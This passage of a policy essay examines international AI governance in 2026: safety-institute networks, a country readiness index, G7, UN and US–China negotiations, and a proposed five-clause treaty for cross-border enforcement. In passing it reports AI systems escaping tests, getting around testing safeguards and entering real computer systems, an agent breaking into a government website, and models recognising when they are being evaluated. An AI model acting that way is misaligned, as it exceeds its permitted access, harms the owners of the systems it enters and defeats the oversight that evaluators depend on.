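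The treaty applies directly to public authorities, but each party chooses how to apply it to private companies. Overheid.nl lists three choices so far. Norway will apply the main duties to private actors, while Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely on its AI Act, so ratifying the treaty gave the Commission no new power over OpenAI.

Other arrangements are voluntary. The international network of AI safety institutes began in November 2024 with ten founding members, including the United States, the EU and Britain but not China. It has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) notes that the network has run joint tests, including of AI agents, and published points of agreement on automated evaluations. This makes it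 easier for one institute to use another's results, but no member has to share them.

Some pairs of institutes work more closely. The United States and Britain signed a memorandum on joint testing in April 2024, and by the end of that year their institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. A wider technology agreement in September 2025 also covered the two institutes. Three months later, the United States reportedly paused that agreement over unrelated trade disputes, which it could do without breaking any treaty.

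In August 2025 the United Nations created a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can order a government or company to do anything. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) had proposed a similar panel in a paper that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, helped write. The UN panel released a preliminary report in July 2026, and the first dialogue took place in Geneva that month. China has promoted a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose purposes include safe AI development. Also that month, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found it.

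### How ready countries are to enforce across borders

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also led an assessment of how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier AI risks by 31 August 2026. Zeng works at two institutions in Beijing, where the publisher, the World Internet Conference, is also based. The sample includes the United States, China, Britain, South Korea and three EU countries, but not Ireland, where the largest American developers have their European subsidiaries.

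One of the 22 indicators covers mutual recognition of certification, disputes and cross-border enforcement. The researchers looked for public evidence on six questions about each country:

1. Does its accreditation body belong to an international recognition arrangement?
2. Has it signed a regulatory cooperation arrangement, memorandum or joint statement involving AI with another country?
3. Does it have a way to handle cross-border disputes or complaints about AI?
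4. Since 2024, has it joined another country in an AI investigation, helped with enforcement or exchanged information?
5. Since 2024, have its courts or regulators ruled on a foreign AI provider?
6. Does it review foreign AI services for compliance or control their access to its market?

The answers place each country in one of five tiers.

| Tier | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| S | Yes to all six questions |
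| A | Yes to questions 4 and 5, and to either 3 or 6 |
| B | Yes to either 4 or 5 |
| C | Yes to either 3 or 6 |
| D | None of the above |

At most seven of the 24 countries (fewer than 30%) reached the top two tiers. The scoring gives little credit for signing agreements. A country that had signed a dozen memoranda but could answer yes to only the first two questions would be in the bottom tier.

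However, the indicator doesn't measure whether a regulator can make a foreign developer do anything. Italy's fine on OpenAI would appear to count as a yes to the fifth question, although a court later annulled it. None of the questions covers obtaining a developer's records, collecting a fine or requiring another government to help, and probably fewer countries could do those things. On the other hand, the researchers used only public sources, so they would have missed confidential exchanges between regulators.

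Another indicator covers warnings and joint exercises. Seven countries reached its top two tiers, which required taking part in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario. Twice as many reached the top two tiers of the indicator for participation in international bodies and standards work. Governments seem more willing to attend meetings about AI than to practise responding to an incident together.

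### Negotiations at the end of 2026

*The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) reports that G7 leaders mostly ignored frontier AI at their 2025 summit. It was a major subject at their June 2026 summit, where they met the heads of several developers. *G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a forum in which countries could set common standards. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which governments set up after the 2008 financial crisis. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis wanted the United States to lead, and Carney reportedly said it could.

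Canada now calls its proposal a Technology Stability Board. Evan Solomon, the Canadian AI minister, said in September that the board would evaluate models before their release and that he had discussed it with counterparts in the G7 and the G20 (BNN Bloomberg, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). A G7 board would be very different from a G20 board, because only the G20 includes China. One participant in the June meeting described the aim as common standards "between the democracies". On 3 December, Solomon was still telling reporters that governments needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

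The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from the G20, including China, and a few other economies. It monitors the financial system and makes recommendations (RegTech Analyst, *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions*). Its charter creates no legal rights or duties, so it can't bind its members. Instead it relies on peer pressure, and members review how well others have put agreed standards into practice. It can also spread information quickly. In April 2026, it was collecting members' information on the risks of Claude Mythos to share with regulators and central banks (Claims Journal, 2026). A technology board could collect and share information in the same way after a model escaped from a test.

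The financial board leaves national supervisors to inspect banks. A technology board that evaluated models would have a more ambitious job and would need either the developers' consent or members that could compel them. The EU has such powers. In the United States, President Trump's order of 2 June only encouraged developers to share models with the government a month before release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

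In their joint statement at the UN on 22 September, the 20 countries pointed to AI systems that had got around testing safeguards and entered real computer systems, BNN Bloomberg reports. But they asked UN members only to "explore" creating an international institution. Trump rejected global control of AI in his speech to the General Assembly the same day. At a G20 meeting in North Carolina, American officials also urged other countries to minimise new regulation, according to The Logic.

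The EU renewed its push for a global agreement after the American elections in November. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, saw an opening to raise the subject with the new Congress but expected the effort to take time, according to the *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises. Congress can't make a treaty on its own, because the president negotiates and ratifies treaties, with the approval of two thirds of the Senate. Congress could pass a law letting an American agency help foreign AI regulators, as it did for antitrust regulators in 1994, but Trump could veto it.

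After a summit with China in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) and *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, December 2026) describe what each side said afterwards.

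| Month | Reported agreement | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| September | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | US announcement |
| November | Keep AI "always under human control" | China's account of the talks |
| November | Some "joint guardrails" are necessary | Trump's remarks, without details |
| November | Humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI | Remarks by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but no written statement released after the talks |

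In a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Jeffrey Prescott accused both governments and the AI industry of choosing "ceremony over action". The incident channel could still be useful, particularly if an escaped American model damaged a Chinese network and China suspected an attack. But it would connect only the two main home states, so Australia or South Korea would learn nothing from it unless the United States or China passed the information on.

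Britain may have the next opportunity, since it holds the G20 presidency in 2027. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain could use the presidency to secure global safeguards against losing control of AI, but that it needs the support of the United States and China.

### Reasons for hope and doubt

Governments can agree on binding duties quickly after an accident that frightens all of them. The Chernobyl nuclear reactor exploded in April 1986, during the Cold War, and the Soviet Union acknowledged the accident only after Sweden had detected the radiation. Five months later, the Soviet Union, the United States and China signed a convention that requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. The convention took effect that October.

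The AI incidents of 2026 did far less damage, but they worried people well outside AI regulation. Andrew Bailey, who heads both the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, told G20 finance officials in an August letter that frontier AI risks "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). The Financial Stability Board (2026) summarised the letter as a call for authorities to support safe and responsible release of models. Governments still make binding treaties on other shared problems. Eight countries and the EU have signed a new one on confiscating criminals' assets (Council of Europe, 2026).

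Developers have also asked for limits. Amodei wants governments to be able to block a model if auditors find an unacceptable risk, SiliconANGLE reports. Hassabis proposed a body modelled on the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. Developers would submit models to it up to 30 days before release, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. In December, technology leaders joined King Charles III in unveiling principles to prevent AI's "existential risks", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026).

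These calls weaken the argument that the industry could not tolerate regulation, but they don't show that developers would welcome a foreign regulator. Developers have also objected when their own government intervened. In June, American export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request. According to Claims Journal (2026), both companies called the government's actions excessive for the safety problems involved.

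Rivalry between the United States and China is a serious obstacle, since each worries that the other will gain from any limit on AI. Even scientific cooperation is incomplete. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues lists China, but not the United States, among the countries that nominated experts to its advisory panel. Still, rivalry is a much better reason to reject a cap on AI capabilities than to reject a duty to help investigate accidents. OpenAI, for example, would not fall behind a Chinese competitor by telling Australia how its agent got into a government website.

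Secrecy is harder to overcome. An honest account of an AI's escape may reveal a weakness in the laboratory's security that a spy could exploit, or a hacking method that the home state's intelligence services want to keep secret. The host state may also have spies who could use this information.

Sceptics also doubt that anyone could verify compliance with an AI treaty. Inspectors can look for chemical factories and stockpiles, but a model is a file that a developer can copy to another data centre. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so inspectors could miss a dangerous ability even with full access. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggest exploring technical solutions, such as audits that protect secrets and chips that make facts about their use provable.

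These doubts count heavily against a treaty that limits which models a developer may build. Compliance would be easier to check under a treaty that only requires governments to help each other. It is easy to see whether the United States answered a letter within 30 days, but harder to tell whether the answer was complete.

### A minimal agreement in five clauses

A treaty could let each country write its own AI rules and require other governments only to help enforce them. This would require much less of states than Trager and colleagues' proposal to certify whole jurisdictions. Five clauses would address the main failures of existing cooperation, and each resembles a clause in a treaty from another field.

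| Clause | Failure it addresses | Treaty with a similar clause | US a party? | China a party? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response deadlines | Requests that wait for years | Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | Yes |
| Information gateway | Laws that stop regulators from sharing | Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters | Original version only | Yes |
| Host's right to act | A passive or lenient home state | UN Convention on the Law of the Sea | No | Yes |
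| Limited grounds for refusal | Refusals that protect a national champion | OECD Anti-Bribery Convention | Yes | No |
| Loss of market access | Promises that a government can break at no cost | Montreal Protocol | Yes | Yes |

If Australia were investigating a break-in by an American developer's agent, the first clause would require the United States to acknowledge an urgent request within 24 hours and answer it fully within 30 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members ten days to answer another member's question about suspected violations, and the International Health Regulations give countries 24 hours to send the World Health Organization at least a first reply about a possible outbreak. The clause would have to cover the investigation itself, for which the GDPR originally set no deadline. A government could still send a prompt but useless answer, so deadlines need support from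 the other clauses.

The gateway clause would require each country to let its AI regulator obtain safety records from developers and send them to partners, who would have to keep them confidential. The tax convention, which has more than 140 participating jurisdictions, has since a 2010 revision required a country to use its own powers to collect information for another, even if it doesn't need the information for its own taxes. A country also can't refuse a request just because a bank holds the records. The convention goes further than the EU's antitrust agreement with Switzerland, which covers only evidence an authority already has. The United States signed the revision but has not ratified it. The United States would also need a new federal law before it could comply with a similar clause for AI, and screening like IOSCO's could check that it had passed one.

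The third clause would let the home state go first. If the United States opened its own case, Australia would pause any penalty for six months. Australia could proceed if the United States did nothing, or immediately if the harm was severe. The law of the sea has a similar rule for some pollution by foreign ships. A coastal state must suspend its case if the country where the ship is registered brings charges within six months, unless the coastal state suffered major damage or the country of registration has repeatedly failed to enforce the rules. The comparison with AI is fairly close, because shipowners can choose a country of registration with weak supervision.

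Once Australia passed its own law, it could fine a developer without the clause. The clause would add an American promise not to retaliate with tariffs or visa bans if Australia followed the agreed steps. In return, American officials would get the first chance to deal with the company. This would partly address their complaint about foreign overreach.

The fourth clause would limit the reasons for refusing to help. A home state could withhold details that would help someone build a weapon or carry out an attack that still works, but it would have to supply everything else. It could not refuse on the grounds that a fine would hurt an important company. The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention similarly forbids members to let national economic interest, relations with another country or the identity of the company influence a bribery case.

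A British case shows how a government can avoid such a rule. In December 2006, the Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into the arms maker BAE Systems' dealings with Saudi Arabia after the Saudis threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism. The authorities cited national security, not BAE's business, as the reason, and Britain's highest court upheld the decision in 2008. A government could make the same national security argument about almost any frontier developer.

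The last clause would penalize states that refuse to cooperate. If a panel of members found that a home state had repeatedly broken the agreement, the others would stop accepting new models from its developers until it cooperated. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and every UN member has now joined. Countries also joined because companies found substitutes for the chemicals and richer countries agreed to help poorer ones with the costs. China joined in 1991, the year after that funding agreement.

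Excluding a developer would be unfair if it wanted to answer Australia's questions but its government forbade it. The clause could exempt any developer that gave the evidence directly to the host, which would also encourage developers to press their governments to cooperate. Limiting the ban to new models would let hospitals and businesses keep using the older models they already had.

### Which clause would states resist most?

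The current American administration would certainly oppose the loss of market access, and many host states would hesitate to give up the best new models. But the United States and China have both joined treaties with trade penalties, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, which restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined.

The United States and China would probably fight hard to keep the right to refuse on national security grounds. The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closest to limiting that right. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a site in another member's territory. The inspected country may cover sensitive equipment but can't simply turn the inspectors away. No member used this procedure in the treaty's first 25 years. When Congress wrote the convention into American law in 1998, it let the president deny an inspection that might threaten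 national security. A future president would surely want the same power over inspections of frontier AI laboratories, and China would be unlikely to accept a stricter rule than the United States.

Supervised access to records, like that given to American audit inspectors in Hong Kong, may be the most that either state would accept. The home state would have to show the foreign experts some records, but it would still decide which ones.

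The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia could start without the United States or China by agreeing to share what developers tell them, answer each other's requests within a fixed time and coordinate any restrictions. A developer that refused to answer one member would risk losing sales in all of them. The members would still have trouble obtaining records held only in California, and most of them would need stronger AI laws before they had much evidence to share.

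The United States may eventually have its own reason to join. Americans use Chinese models, so the country is also a host state, and it has no good way to get safety records from a laboratory in Hangzhou. A treaty that required China to provide them would also require the United States to answer similar requests about OpenAI and Anthropic.
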